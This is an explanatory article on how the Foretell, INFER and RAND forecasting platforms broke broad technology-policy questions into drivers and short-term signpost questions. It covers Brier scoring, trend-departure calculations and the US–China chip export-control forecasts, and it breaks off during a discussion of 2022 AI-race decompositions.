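# Issue Decomposition at Foretell and INFER: Breaking Policy Questions into Forecasts

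## Why Foretell broke policy questions into smaller ones

Foretell was a crowd forecasting platform, a website where volunteers estimated the probability of future events and the operator combined their estimates into one number. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened it in June 2020 as a pilot project on technology and security policy. The University of Maryland and then the RAND Corporation took it over under new names, and it closed in 2026. Analysts developed its questions through issue decomposition. They started from a broad policy question, listed the trends and conditions that push the answer one way or another (the drivers), and then wrote short-term questions whose answers show how each driver is moving (the signpost questions).

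Foretell broke policy questions into smaller ones because nobody can score an answer to a question whose terms are too vague. An official deciding on export controls or a research budget would want to know whether the United States is losing its lead in AI, for example, but two people who agree on every fact can still disagree about what counts as a lead. J. Peter Scoblic, a foresight researcher, and Philip Tetlock, a University of Pennsylvania professor who studies political forecasting, explain this problem using the clairvoyance test in *A Better Crystal Ball*, a 2020 article in Foreign Affairs. A question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could answer it without having to ask what it means. "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes, but "Will I fall in love?" does not.

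Questions that can be settled beyond dispute tend to be narrow. In 2022 the platform's users were forecasting the price of a ton of aluminum on June 1, whether Republika Srpska would secede from Bosnia-Herzegovina by the following April, and which semiconductor company would have the most revenue that year, according to Maryland Today's *Project Seeks the Wisdom—and Foresight—of the Crowd*. The answer to any one of these questions is little help to an official writing a strategy.

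Tetlock, Scoblic and the psychologist Barbara Mellers wrote in the journal Science in 2017 that "the specificity required to make questions rigorously resolvable precludes asking 'big' questions." Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) quote this line in *Future Indices*, the CSET brief on Foretell's method, and treat the conflict as one case of a general measurement problem. "US–China tensions" can't be measured directly, so an analyst has to find observable stand-ins, such as trade volumes or visa numbers, and accept that no single one captures the whole.

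### Scenarios and odds

Foretell's method joins two older ways of thinking about the future, and their practitioners have often regarded each other with suspicion.

Scenario planning developed at RAND after the Second World War. Nuclear war had no precedent, so planners could not work out odds from past cases. Herman Kahn, a mathematician and physicist at RAND, instead wrote imagined histories to supply what he called "ersatz experience." Businesses later made the technique more structured by picking two critical uncertainties, taking the extremes of each, and describing the four worlds that result. A 2020 RAND report on Chinese grand strategy ends with four such worlds, set about thirty years ahead, in which China is triumphant, ascendant, stagnant or imploding.

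Scenarios like these are meant to loosen planners' assumptions, not to predict the future, which makes them hard to act on. If China may rise, fall or do anything in between, a government can look for a policy that works tolerably in every case, but Page and colleagues point out that such robustness involves trade-offs. As one scenario becomes more probable, hedging against the others makes less sense, and scenario planning gives officials no way to judge when it is no longer worthwhile.

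Stories also mislead people about likelihood. Each added detail makes a story easier to believe but less probable, since every detail has to come true. People may rate a war with China that starts with a clash in the Taiwan Strait as likelier than a war with China from any cause. That is impossible, because the second category includes the first.

Probabilistic forecasting has the opposite strengths. A forecaster estimates the probability that a clearly defined event will happen by a deadline, and later finds out how accurate the estimate was. Good forecasters can estimate the chance that a skirmish with the Chinese navy in the South China Sea will kill at least two Americans by December 31, but not how far China will threaten American interests over the coming decades, because "interest" and "threat" have no agreed definition. Scoblic and Tetlock call the scenario planner's view too panoramic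 and the forecaster's too narrow.

### How a crowd makes a forecast, and how to score it

Participants on the platform, which was called INFER in its Maryland years, entered a probability between 0 and 100 percent and a short written rationale. INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) describes the crowd forecast as at first the mean of all individual forecasts, with a planned change to give more weight to people with better track records. If three people forecast 50, 60 and 85 percent, the mean, and so the crowd forecast, would be 65 percent. Participants could revise their forecasts as often as they liked, so the crowd forecast changed as news came in.

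The platform measured accuracy with the Brier score, which weather forecasters also use. For each possible outcome, take the probability the forecaster gave it, subtract 1 if the outcome happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result; then add up the squares. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives 70 percent to "yes" and so 30 percent to "no." If the answer turns out to be yes, the score is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18. If it turns out to be no, the score is (0.7 − 0)² + (0.3 − 1)² = 0.98. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.5 whatever happens. Complete certainty scores 0 when right and 2 when wrong. (Some people count only the "yes" term, which halves all these numbers.)

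The score squares the errors so that forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance of an event is *p* but reports *q*, the expected score is 2*p*(1 − *q*)² + 2(1 − *p*)*q*², which is lowest, and so best, when *q* equals *p*. Exaggerating or hedging makes the expected score worse. Chris Adams, a RAND analyst who took part in one of the platform's tournaments, says in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* that he sometimes held the right view with too little confidence, and that this hurt his score. For an event that happens, a forecast of 60 percent scores 0.32 and a forecast of 90 percent scores 0.02.

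The same arithmetic explains part of the appeal of crowds. Those two forecasters have an average score of 0.17, but the simple average of their forecasts, 75 percent, scores 0.125. When forecasts are combined this way, the crowd's score always equals its members' average score minus a quantity that grows with their disagreement, so the crowd can never do worse than its members do on average. It can still do much worse than its best member, and averaging doesn't reduce a mistake that everyone makes.

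The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, funded a four-year tournament called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) to see how much a crowd's forecasts could improve on a plain average. Competing teams estimated the likelihood of geopolitical events between a month and a year away. In a class for Edge (2015), Tetlock recalled that IARPA had asked the teams to beat the unweighted average of the crowd by 20 percent in the first year, rising to 50 percent in the fourth. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and Mellers led, passed the fourth-year target in its first year and stayed above it. The team had recruited thousands of volunteers, trained them to think in probabilities, and combined their judgments more carefully than a simple average does. Scoblic and Tetlock add that its best forecasters scored 30 percent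 better than career CIA analysts who could see classified information. Tetlock is a source for both accounts and led the winning team, but IARPA set the targets and the questions had checkable answers.

Human volunteers are no longer the only source of such forecasts. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its benchmark (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

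The tournament's questions had to be narrow and near-term, which limited their usefulness to policymakers. Scoblic and Tetlock concede that even the best forecasters' results become hard to distinguish from random guessing when forecasting three to five years ahead, and strategy mostly concerns that period and beyond.

### Clusters of questions

As a remedy, Tetlock proposed in a 2017 paper for IARPA that tournaments use clusters of short-term questions instead of asking one question at a time. Each question could be scored by itself, and the clusters could "collectively tip the scales of plausibility in high-stakes debates." His 2020 article with Scoblic extends this idea by tying the clusters to scenarios.

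Their worked example uses RAND's four scenarios for China's future. To judge whether China is heading toward the triumphant scenario, they suggest asking whether it will control Itu Aba, an island in the South China Sea that Taiwan holds, on December 31, 2020; whether its economy will grow by more than ten percent in 2023; and when its state broadcaster will overtake Voice of America in weekly viewership among African audiences. If the Itu Aba forecast rose from 10 to 20 percent, the US Navy would want to know at once, but that change alone should hardly settle a debate about China's place in the world in 2050. If the forecasts for all these questions move the same way, however, Washington has grounds to rethink its strategy. As the answers come in, analysts revise the scenarios and write new questions.

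Intelligence agencies had been doing something similar for decades, which they called indications and warnings. In the early 1960s American analysts listed actions, such as large troop maneuvers, that might come before an attack by the Soviet bloc and China. Such lists have known weaknesses. People who have vividly imagined a future start to see signs of it everywhere, and analysts can disagree about which troop maneuvers count as "large". Scoblic and Tetlock answer that a question precise enough for the clairvoyance test prevents such disagreements, and that analysts can deliberately choose questions whose answers would count against a scenario. Their main argument is that an item on a checklist can be marked only once the event has happened, whereas a forecast can change months earlier. This seems their best argument, since it depends only on crowds being decent at short-range forecasts,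 and ACE gave good evidence that they are.

A harder problem is knowing which events matter. Axios' *A new science of prediction* gives the example of CRISPR, a gene-editing technique whose discoverers had just won a Nobel Prize when the article appeared. According to the article, no journalist wrote about the original paper when it came out in 2012. Scoblic and Tetlock's answer is to ask a cluster of varied questions, which limits the damage from any one bad pick, as a varied stock portfolio does.

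That helps, but the main difficulty remains, which is that analysts must still judge how strongly each signpost favors one scenario over another. If analysts think a Chinese takeover of Itu Aba is three times as likely when China is heading toward triumph as when it is heading toward stagnation, a takeover should triple their odds of the first against the second. Analysts who think it equally likely in both cases should not change their odds at all, however accurate the crowd's forecast about the island was. A Brier score on the island question does not test the factor of three. Diversity among signposts also has a limit, because several may respond to one cause, as growth and trade both would in a recession. Three signposts pointing the same way then provide little more evidence than one.

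CSET adopted what Page and colleagues call a simplified version of the 2017 proposal. Foretell was already running when the Foreign Affairs article came out. CSET's *Introducing Foretell* (2020) set scenarios three to seven years ahead and signpost questions three to eighteen months ahead, roughly the range in which forecasters had done well. For instance, rising tension between the United States and China was a driver of a possible new cold war, and forecasters could track it through total trade between the two countries by the end of 2020 or the chance of military conflict in the South China Sea by September 2020. The full procedure had five steps, and the last two were to compare the crowd's forecasts with an extension of past trends and to combine the differences across questions.

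Decomposition was also meant to help with presentation. CSET observed in a later report that policymakers had not made regular use of crowd forecasts, partly because it is hard to tell why a number matters without context. A forecast of next year's trade volume is more useful to an official who can see which driver it belongs to and which larger question that driver bears on.

### From Georgetown to Maryland to RAND

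CSET ran Foretell with Cultivate Labs, which built the software and stayed with the platform until it closed. By October 2020 Foretell had about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students in relevant fields. In January 2022 it became part of INFER (Integrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk), a program at the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS). In *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking*, Russell (2022) told the forecasters, by then more than 2,000, that US government policymakers would now define the questions. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, funded INFER, having recommended $7,993,780 over two years for two forecasting platforms at ARLIS. RAND took over in February 2024 and launched the platform as the RAND Forecasting Initiative that September (RAND, 2024). It was still inviting the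 public to suggest questions in March 2026, but by August the site was a read-only archive. RAND has not published the date of the closure or the reason for it. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had closed its Forecasting Fund on March 30, but no public document links the two closures.

The archive that RAND left online lists 3,433 forecasters, who made 200,901 forecasts over seven seasons, an average of about 59 each, and wrote 183,752 rationales. The platform published 409 questions and scored 298 of them. The other 111 can't be used to measure the crowd's accuracy.

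## How the method worked, step by step

Page and colleagues described Foretell's procedure in five steps. Analysts broke a scenario into drivers, chose metrics for each driver, collected past data and crowd forecasts on those metrics, measured how far the forecasts departed from the past trend, and combined the departures. Page and colleagues illustrated the procedure with the question of what the world of technology and security would look like in 2025.

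### Three scenarios for 2025

The analysts built their scenarios with the two-by-two technique that businesses use. They asked whether tensions between the United States and China would rise or fall, and whether the US AI industry would boom or decline. That gives four combinations. *Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today* (Aiken and Page, 2020) describes the three that CSET wrote up.

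In the Domestic and Securitized scenario, tensions are high and the AI industry is weak. The economy got worse through 2021 and never recovered, the American and Chinese economies have almost completely separated, and the companies big enough to survive the slump dominate American technology. Little private money remains for speculative AI projects, defense funding has grown, and AI research has become less open.

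In the Virtually Integrated scenario, tensions are low and the industry booms. The economy rebounds after 2020, and technology companies that hired remote staff to get through the pandemic build global workforces. In the Tense Economic-Security Balance scenario, the industry booms despite high tensions. The U.S. government must repeatedly choose between security and growth, and technology companies resist security restrictions on hiring and trade more boldly.

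CSET left out the world with low tensions and a weak AI industry, and its analysts gave two different reasons. In June 2020 Aiken and Page wrote that the most likely cause of such a world was an "AI winter," a collapse of funding and interest in AI, which would make AI less central to security policy. In October Page and colleagues wrote that they had consulted experts and judged the scenario unlikely. The June reason is easier to defend, since a planner can fairly ignore a world in which the topic hardly matters. Dropping a scenario because it seems unlikely decides in advance part of what the forecasts were supposed to find out. The omission also means that the only remaining scenario with a weak AI industry, Domestic and Securitized, has high tensions, so falling AI investment counts toward it even if relations with China are improving.

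### From scenarios to questions

For each scenario, the analysts asked what they would expect to see in the next three to eighteen months if the world were moving toward it. Aiken and Page listed seven drivers for the Domestic and Securitized scenario: rising US–China tensions, more Defense Department investment in AI research and development, less commercial investment in it, less migration of skilled workers, no growth in remote technology work, less open research, and supply chains becoming less international. For Virtually Integrated, they listed the opposite of all seven, plus growing public interest in automation.

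The next step was to find metrics for the drivers. In the October example, four metrics represented US–China tensions:

- the value of goods traded between the two countries
- the share of O visas, which are for people of extraordinary ability, that went to Chinese nationals
- the share of Americans with an unfavorable view of China in a Pew survey
- the number of sorties Japan's air force flew against Chinese aircraft

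Each metric became at least one question with a date, such as what the total value of US–China goods trade would be in 2021. The visa metric became two questions, one assuming Donald Trump would win the 2020 election and one assuming Joe Biden would, presumably because visa policy depended on the winner.

Some drivers never reached this stage. The June list for Tense Economic-Security Balance had eight drivers, and for three of them, including growing conflict over how open research should be, the entry under "metric" was "Seeking suggestions." The October example covered only three of the eight. It included none of the domestic political fights that set the scenario apart, which are much harder to count than job postings or company revenue.

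### Measuring surprise

CSET then collected each metric's past values and extended them with exponential smoothing, a standard statistical formula that estimates a series' current level, trend and seasonal pattern, giving more weight to recent values. This produced the historical projection and a 95 percent confidence interval around it, a range that should contain the actual value 95 percent of the time if the old pattern holds.

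The forecasters saw the past values and then made their own forecasts. They could take account of elections, tariffs and the pandemic, which the formula could not. The gap between the two numbers shows how much the crowd expected the future to differ from the past, and dividing it by the width of the interval puts all metrics on one scale:

trend departure = (crowd forecast − historical projection) ÷ width of the 95 percent interval

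The crowd forecast that US–China trade in 2021 would be $505 billion, which was $142 billion below the historical projection of $647 billion. The projection's interval was $156 billion wide. The formula divides −142 by 156, which gives −0.9. Page and colleagues entered this as +0.9 because less trade points to more tension. In a later analysis, CSET kept the minus signs.

Dividing by the interval's width matters because some series vary more than others. In 2019 trade was $109 billion below its projection, a smaller dollar gap than the crowd expected for 2021. But trade had been steady before then, so the interval was only $71 billion wide and the departure was 1.5. The 2019 drop then made the historical data more erratic, which widened the interval for 2021.

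The scale is easy to misread because the divisor is the full width of the interval, which puts the edge of a symmetric interval at 0.5, not 1. A departure of 0.9 is far outside the range that past data would suggest. If the projection's errors follow a normal distribution, it is about 3.6 standard deviations from the projection. CSET's later analysis nevertheless counted anything from 0.3 to 1 as a "moderate" departure and only values above 1 as "large," though CSET acknowledged in a footnote that it had chosen these boundaries arbitrarily.

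Trend departure measures how far the crowd expects a metric to move off its past trend. If Japan had flown 50 more sorties each year for a decade and the crowd expected 50 more next year, the departure would be zero, although most people would say that tensions were rising. The sorties metric did have a departure of zero in the October example, which could mean either that sorties were flat or that they were rising steadily. The formula also uses only the crowd's point estimate, so a crowd that is sure of $505 billion and a crowd split between $400 billion and $610 billion produce the same number. Page and colleagues planned to study the full spread of the forecasts later.

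### Combining the departures

The last step was to put the pieces back together. The four tension metrics had departures of 0.9 for trade, 1.1 for visas, 0.5 for public opinion and 0 for Japanese sorties. Their simple average is 0.6. An analyst who thinks trade especially important and the sorties unimportant could instead give trade a weight of 50 percent, the sorties 10 percent and the other two 20 percent each:

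0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.77, or about 0.8

Page and colleagues offered these weights only as an illustration. The choice of weights makes little difference here, because either way the crowd expected tensions to rise faster than the past trend.

They did the same for four other drivers and noted which way each result pointed for each scenario.

| Driver | Trend departure | Domestic and Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Economic-Security Balance |
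|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising US–China tensions | 0.6 | for | against | for |
| Rising Defense Department AI investment | 0.2 | for | against | for |
| Rising commercial AI investment | 0.2 | against | for | for |
| Rising skilled migration | −0.3 | for | against | not a driver |
| Growing remote tech economy | 5.2 | against | for | not a driver |

They concluded from this that "Domestic and Securitized" and "Tense Economic-Security Balance" were in a close race, and that the world was moving away from "Virtually Integrated". They did not calculate a score for any scenario, although they wrote that the same averaging could in principle produce one.

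Doing that calculation with their published numbers gives the opposite answer. Each scenario's score is the simple average of its drivers' departures, counted as positive where they point toward the scenario and negative where they point away. Virtually Integrated comes first with (−0.6 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.3 + 5.2) ÷ 5 = 0.86. Tense Economic-Security Balance gets 0.33, and Domestic and Securitized, one of their two front-runners, comes last with −0.86.

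The whole reversal comes from one metric, the share of software engineering job postings that would allow remote work in early 2021. Its departure of 5.2 would be about 20 standard deviations under a normal distribution. A departure that large mostly shows that the old trend was no longer a useful guide, probably because the pandemic had sent office workers home. The next table, which also isn't in the brief, shows how much the ranking depends on how this metric is treated.

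| Way of scoring | Domestic and Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Economic-Security Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all drivers | −0.86 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Average of drivers, without remote jobs | 0.23 | −0.23 | 0.33 |
| Average of all individual metrics | −0.24 | 0.24 | 0.39 |

Without remote jobs, the order matches what Page and colleagues concluded. Averaging the eleven metrics without first grouping them into drivers also puts Tense Economic-Security Balance first, but with Virtually Integrated second. The grouping matters because remote work had only one metric, which made up a fifth of the score for Virtually Integrated, while trade was one of four metrics that together made up a fifth.

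Page and colleagues stopped before a second round of averaging. Until they had more metrics and drivers, they wrote, it would magnify errors in selecting and weighting them "without adding offsetting insight." The calculation supports this, but it is harder to reconcile with the brief's claim that technical choices matter little because the method looks only for big changes. That claim is plausible for a single metric, since remote job postings would stand out under almost any formula. It fails for scenarios, because the biggest change in the data determines the ranking under one reasonable choice and not under another.

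Their own reading avoided the problem by relying mainly on the direction of each departure and much less on its size. In the example, three of three drivers pointed toward Tense Economic-Security Balance, three of five toward Domestic and Securitized, and two of five toward Virtually Integrated. Counting directions keeps one extreme value from dominating the result, but it treats a departure of 0.2, which is well inside the interval, the same as one of 5.2.

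### Why a trend departure is not a probability

Better weights would not turn these scores into probabilities, because a trend departure measures how surprising a forecast is given the past. A scenario's probability also depends on how likely the scenario was to begin with and, as with Itu Aba, on how much more likely the result is under that scenario than under the others.

If the pandemic would have pushed companies into remote hiring whether or not relations with China improved, a surge in remote jobs is about equally likely in all three scenarios, so even a very surprising surge would be almost no evidence for any of them. A small fall in trade could be much better evidence if it would rarely happen while tensions were easing.

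To turn forecasts into scenario probabilities, analysts would have to estimate each metric's value in each scenario. Suppose they expected trade in 2021 to be $450 billion on a path toward high tensions and $650 billion on a path toward low tensions (both figures are invented). The crowd's forecast of $505 billion would then correspond to a weight of 72.5 percent on the high-tension path, because 0.725 × 450 + 0.275 × 650 = 505. Foretell's scenarios specified only whether each driver should go up or down, so this calculation was not possible.

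Central banks face a similar problem because they use both stories about how the economy might go wrong and statistical forecasts of growth. In *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, Adrian, Giannone and colleagues (2026) propose giving each scenario its own full probability distribution of outcomes, then choosing scenario weights that are consistent with a separate forecast distribution. Scenario writers have to do much more under this approach because they must put numbers on their stories, and the weights can be no better than those numbers.

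Trend departure makes more sense as an alarm. Page and colleagues imagine two policymakers who disagree about whether the country is heading for Domestic and Securitized but agree on what to do if it is. A system that tracks dozens of metrics and flags those departing from their past trends could alert both policymakers when to look again. It wouldn't need to produce a probability, though someone would still have to judge whether each alarm was relevant. Forecasters who wanted a particular policy could also rig the alarm by entering false forecasts. Page and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think it is too small, in the abstract, to outweigh the benefits.

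### Asking the people in the debate

In the next version of the method, CSET relied less on its own analysts to choose the drivers. In an "issue campaign," the staff first interviewed people with a stake in a policy question. Foretell's *Issue Campaigns combine stakeholder and crowd judgment to inform complex policy issues* uses the future of the relationship between the Defense Department and Silicon Valley as its example. The staff asked officials, industry professionals and academics what shaped the relationship and how they would measure its current state. They collected these stakeholders' forecasts on each metric before publishing the questions to the crowd.

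The stakeholders' forecasts give some indication of which metrics matter. Those who expected the relationship to improve over five years forecast half a billion dollars more in 2024 defense contracts for the five biggest technology companies than those who did not. Because the two groups differed, the crowd's forecast of contract spending could count in favor of one side, which it could not have done if they had given the same figure. Comparing the groups' forecasts is an improvement on the 2020 brief, which did not test the link between a metric and the larger question. But the comparison tests only what the stakeholders believe, and they could all be wrong about what contract spending reveals.

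### Drivers, sub-drivers and signals at INFER

When Foretell became part of INFER in 2022, the decomposition no longer had to start from a scenario. The framework in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022, updated 2024) starts from a strategic issue or question. It divides the issue into drivers, divides any driver that is too broad into sub-drivers, and ends with signals, the metrics or events that the forecast questions cover. Cultivate Labs developed the process from structured analytic techniques, the step-by-step reasoning methods that US intelligence analysts use.

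In an example from the University of Maryland's laboratory, the question is how green trends affect an oil and gas company. The drivers are unfavorable regulation, changing patterns of energy production and wider use of electric vehicles. For the electric vehicle driver, an analyst might add charging networks as a sub-driver and ask how many public chargers a country will have by the end of the year.

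Allowing events as signals made the framework more flexible. A trend departure requires a historical series, which a one-time event such as a trade truce doesn't have. Aiken and Page had listed a trade truce and trade bans on specific companies as metrics in June 2020, but neither was in the October example. INFER could ask about such events directly and use the crowd's probability unchanged. But it lost the common scale that let CSET compare trade with visas, because a 30 percent chance of a truce can't be meaningfully averaged with a forecast of $505 billion in trade.

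INFER called the final step recomposition. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, staff and subject experts combine the forecasts using their understanding of how the parts interact. The result can be a dashboard, a summary report or an index. A dashboard can show the forecasts side by side and leave the judgment to the reader, while a summary report includes a written judgment. An index needs explicit weights, so it has the same problem as the scenario scores above.

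ARLIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about using crowdsourced forecasting to “augment collective intelligence”* tells prospective users that recomposition lets them understand the likelihood of each driver and, ultimately, the outcome of the strategic issue. But it gives no rule for deriving the outcome from the drivers' likelihoods, so two careful analysts could reach different conclusions about the issue from the same forecasts.

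### Integrated Strategic Forecasting

In 2026 Anca Agachi and Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen of RAND and Molly Hickman of Metaculus, another forecasting platform, published a revised method in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*. Their method again starts with scenarios, which it breaks into drivers, sub-drivers and signals, as INFER did with strategic questions. It also adds a test for choosing the questions and a stage for revising the scenarios in light of the answers.

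The test is value of information, which means how much an answer would help someone make a judgment or decision. One simple measure is how far the answer should move an analyst's beliefs on average. Suppose an analyst thinks high and low US–China tensions are equally likely, and puts the chance of a naval clash this year at 30 percent in the first case and 10 percent in the second. A clash would raise the probability of high tensions from 50 to 75 percent, and a year without one would lower it to about 44 percent. A clash has a 20 percent chance overall, so the average movement is 0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 6.25 = 10 percentage points.

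If the two chances were instead 3 percent and 1 percent, a clash would still be three times as likely under high tensions, but it would almost never happen, so the average movement would fall to about 1 point. An event that is equally likely on both paths produces no movement. By this test, the remote jobs question might not have made the list, even though it had by far the largest trend departure in CSET's example.

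To measure the value of information this way, analysts have to estimate how likely each answer is under each scenario, a step CSET's brief did not call for. These estimates are guesses, but writing them down lets colleagues dispute them before the forecasts come in, when nobody knows which guess will suit their side.

Once the questions are open, analysts feed the crowd's probabilities and written rationales back into the scenarios. If a question resolves surprisingly or against a key assumption, they revisit the scenarios and the decomposition, and they brief policymakers at points that fit the planning cycle. In CSET's example, a departure of 5.2 would have been a reason to ask whether remote work still belonged among the signs of better relations with China. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, also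 fit forecasting into scenario planning and other established techniques as a supplement, not a replacement.

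## What was asked about AI and US–China competition

In December 2020, six months after Foretell opened, CSET applied its method to the chip trade between the United States and China. China bought most of its chips abroad, and the plants it was building to make more of its own depended on American, Japanese and Dutch machines. Saif Khan and Michael Page, writing for CSET Foretell, chose China's access to foreign chips and its access to foreign chipmaking equipment as the two drivers. Each driver has two possible outcomes, which gives four scenarios.

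| Export controls tighten on | What Khan and Page expected |
|---|---|
| Neither | China keeps importing chips while it builds up its own industry. Its share of world chipmaking capacity rises from 15 percent in 2020 to 24 percent by 2030, and the United States and its allies slowly lose leverage. |
| Equipment only | China's plans for advanced plants stall. It stays dependent on imported chips, so the United States and its allies can still threaten to cut them off. |
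| Chips only | China suffers setbacks, then subsidizes its own chipmakers, which buy more foreign equipment. American chip companies lose revenue and spend less on research. |
| Both | China struggles to make anything beyond older types of chip. Supply chains split in two, and American and allied companies suffer lasting harm. |

These scenarios are simpler than the ones CSET wrote for 2025. They have two drivers instead of seven or eight, and CSET kept all four combinations.

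Khan and Page chose seven metrics. Three were for chips: China's total imports, US exports to China, and changes in export policy. Another three measured the same things for equipment, and the seventh was the share of revenue that the five largest equipment makers earned in China. CSET turned six of the seven into forecast questions, leaving out changes in chip export policy, which later mattered a great deal.

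### What the crowd expected in 2021

The question on equipment makers' revenue covered Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States, Tokyo Electron of Japan and ASML of the Netherlands. Forecasters had to say what share of the five companies' combined 2021 revenue would come from China. RAND Forecasting Initiative's archive lists 84 forecasts from 63 people by the time the question closed in April 2021. The final crowd forecast was:

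- 4 percent on a share below 20 percent
- 14 percent on a share from 20 to 25 percent
- 44 percent on a share above 25 and up to 30 percent
- 29 percent on a share above 30 and up to 35 percent
- 8 percent on anything higher

The actual share was above 25 and no more than 30 percent, so the Brier score is

(0.44 − 1)² + 0.04² + 0.14² + 0.29² + 0.08² ≈ 0.43

Someone who knew nothing and gave each range 20 percent would have scored (0.2 − 1)² + 4 × 0.2² = 0.80, much worse than the crowd. This plain version of the score ignores the order of the ranges, so it penalized the 29 percent that the crowd put on the neighboring range as much as it would have penalized 29 percent on the most distant one.

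The crowd also did well on new export controls. It gave a 64 percent chance that none of five named Chinese chipmakers would come under new US controls in 2021, and none did. It did badly on trade, underestimating US chip exports to China in the first half of 2021 and China's chip and equipment imports for the full year. An administrator voided the sixth question, on US equipment exports to China, because of a data error and re-issued it for 2022.

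The table applies the same formula to all five questions that did produce an answer.

| Question | What happened | Crowd's probability for it | Brier score | Score for equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New controls on five Chinese chipmakers, 2021 | None | 64% | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Equipment makers' revenue from China, 2021 | Above 25%, up to 30% | 44% | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| US chip exports to China, first half of 2021 | Above $5.7 billion | 11% | 1.02 | 0.80 |
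| China's equipment imports, 2021 | $40–50 billion | 13% | 1.05 | 0.80 |
| China's chip imports, 2021 | Above $380 billion | 8% | 1.16 | 0.80 |

The crowd's average score is 0.77, the same as equal odds would have earned. Five questions are far too few to judge a crowd by, and the three misses on trade are not independent, since 2021 was a year of chip shortages and surging demand. China's chip imports reached $432 billion that year, 23.6 percent more than in 2020, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war* (2022). That puts the 2020 total at about $350 billion. The crowd's mean forecast for 2021 was $325 billion, which is below the 2020 total, but forecasters made it before the 2020 data was available, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative archive.

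### Which scenario the answers favored

Taken at face value, the 2021 outcomes all favored the scenario in which controls tighten on neither chips nor equipment. China imported more of both than the crowd expected, and its leading chipmakers faced no new controls. The forecasts were less clear. The crowd's 64 percent probability of no new controls also favored this scenario, but its $325 billion forecast for chip imports, compared with the 2020 total, suggested that China's access to chips was shrinking.

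Even the outcomes are hard to interpret. US chip exports to China grew in 2021 partly because Huawei and SMIC, two Chinese companies under American restrictions, were stockpiling chips to soften the effect of sanctions, according to the US International Trade Commission's *Electronic Products*. Under Khan and Page's framework, rising exports are evidence that China still has access to chips, but some of this rise came from companies that had lost access or feared losing it. The revenue metric is a share, so it can fall even when sales to China grow, if sales elsewhere grow faster.

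### The controls of October 2022

In October 2022 the US government restricted both chips and chipmaking equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) put new controls on advanced computing chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking items, and expanded controls on anything destined for Chinese supercomputers or chip plants. In *Seismic Shift*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the package as an effort to impair China's AI and supercomputing capability, and notes that it also stopped American engineers from helping with Chinese chip manufacturing. The package was a large step toward the scenario in which controls tighten on both chips and equipment, at least for the most advanced technology.

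The 2021 questions could not have given warning of this, partly because of their deadline and partly because of how the question on export controls was written. It counted a company only if the Commerce Department added it to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, or if the press reported that the department had told the industry the company was subject to military end-use controls. But the United States can also control a technology, and CSET's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* explains that these "list-based controls" apply to every Chinese buyer, public or private. If the government had issued the October 2022 rule a year earlier, the question could still have resolved as "zero."

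The count was so narrow that it would also have left out the Unverified List, which is for companies whose use of American goods US officials have not been able to check. The government put the memory company YMTC, one of the five chipmakers, on that list the same day it announced the new rule. YMTC then had 60 days to complete a check before the government would start the process of adding it to the Entity List, according to RANE's *The U.S. Deals China's Semiconductor Sector With Its Biggest Blow Yet* (2022). The government added YMTC to the Entity List that December.

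CSET reissued the trade questions for 2022, and the crowd did better on them. It assigned a probability of 71 percent to the correct range for US chip exports to China ($8.5–10 billion), 53 percent to the correct range for China's equipment imports ($35–45 billion) and 36 percent to the correct range for its chip imports (above $410 billion). But the improvement is very weak evidence of better foresight, because these questions stayed open until January 1, 2023, by which time forecasters could look up most of the year's trade figures. The 2021 versions had closed on March 1, 2021.

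The annual totals also hid the effect of the controls. In the last quarter of 2022, US exports of chipmaking equipment to China were 50 percent lower than a year earlier and Dutch exports were 44 percent lower, according to a summary in the Aerospace Corporation's *Chip equipment exports to China tumble as U.S. pushes decoupling*. China's equipment imports for the full year still fell within the range the crowd thought most likely. The next year they reached a record, as China built more plants for older types of chip, according to the Silverado Policy Accelerator's *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Imports* (2024). The trade metrics measured total dollar value, while the controls targeted the most advanced products, so China could lose access to the machines Washington cared about most while spending more on machines overall.

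One-year questions could still have helped if they had been about the government's decisions instead of trade. In January 2022, CSET could have asked whether the Commerce Department would restrict chip exports to China by technical performance before the end of the year. The October rule would have fallen within the deadline, and forecasters could have reacted in September, when the government told Nvidia and AMD to stop selling their advanced AI chips to China. Nobody can know whether the crowd would have given the rule a high probability before then. But the question would at least have measured the missing seventh metric, and readers would have been unlikely to mistake a rising forecast for good news about access.

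### Two ways to break down the AI race

In 2022 INFER asked about competition in AI more broadly, and within six weeks it published two different decompositions. In March, INFER asked whether the United States would keep its competitive advantage in AI. It took six factors from the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that Congress had created to advise on AI and national security:

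- national strategies for AI
- talent
- innovation, including research results, applications and investment
- protection of intellectual property and technology
- microelectronics
- associated technologies, such as quantum computing and biotechnology

In May, INFER's *Who is winning the AI race* (2022) asked which countries would lead in AI research, technology and human capital over the coming decade. Its decomposition had only three factors, the same three named in that strategic question. It used metrics from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which publishes comparable statistics on many countries.

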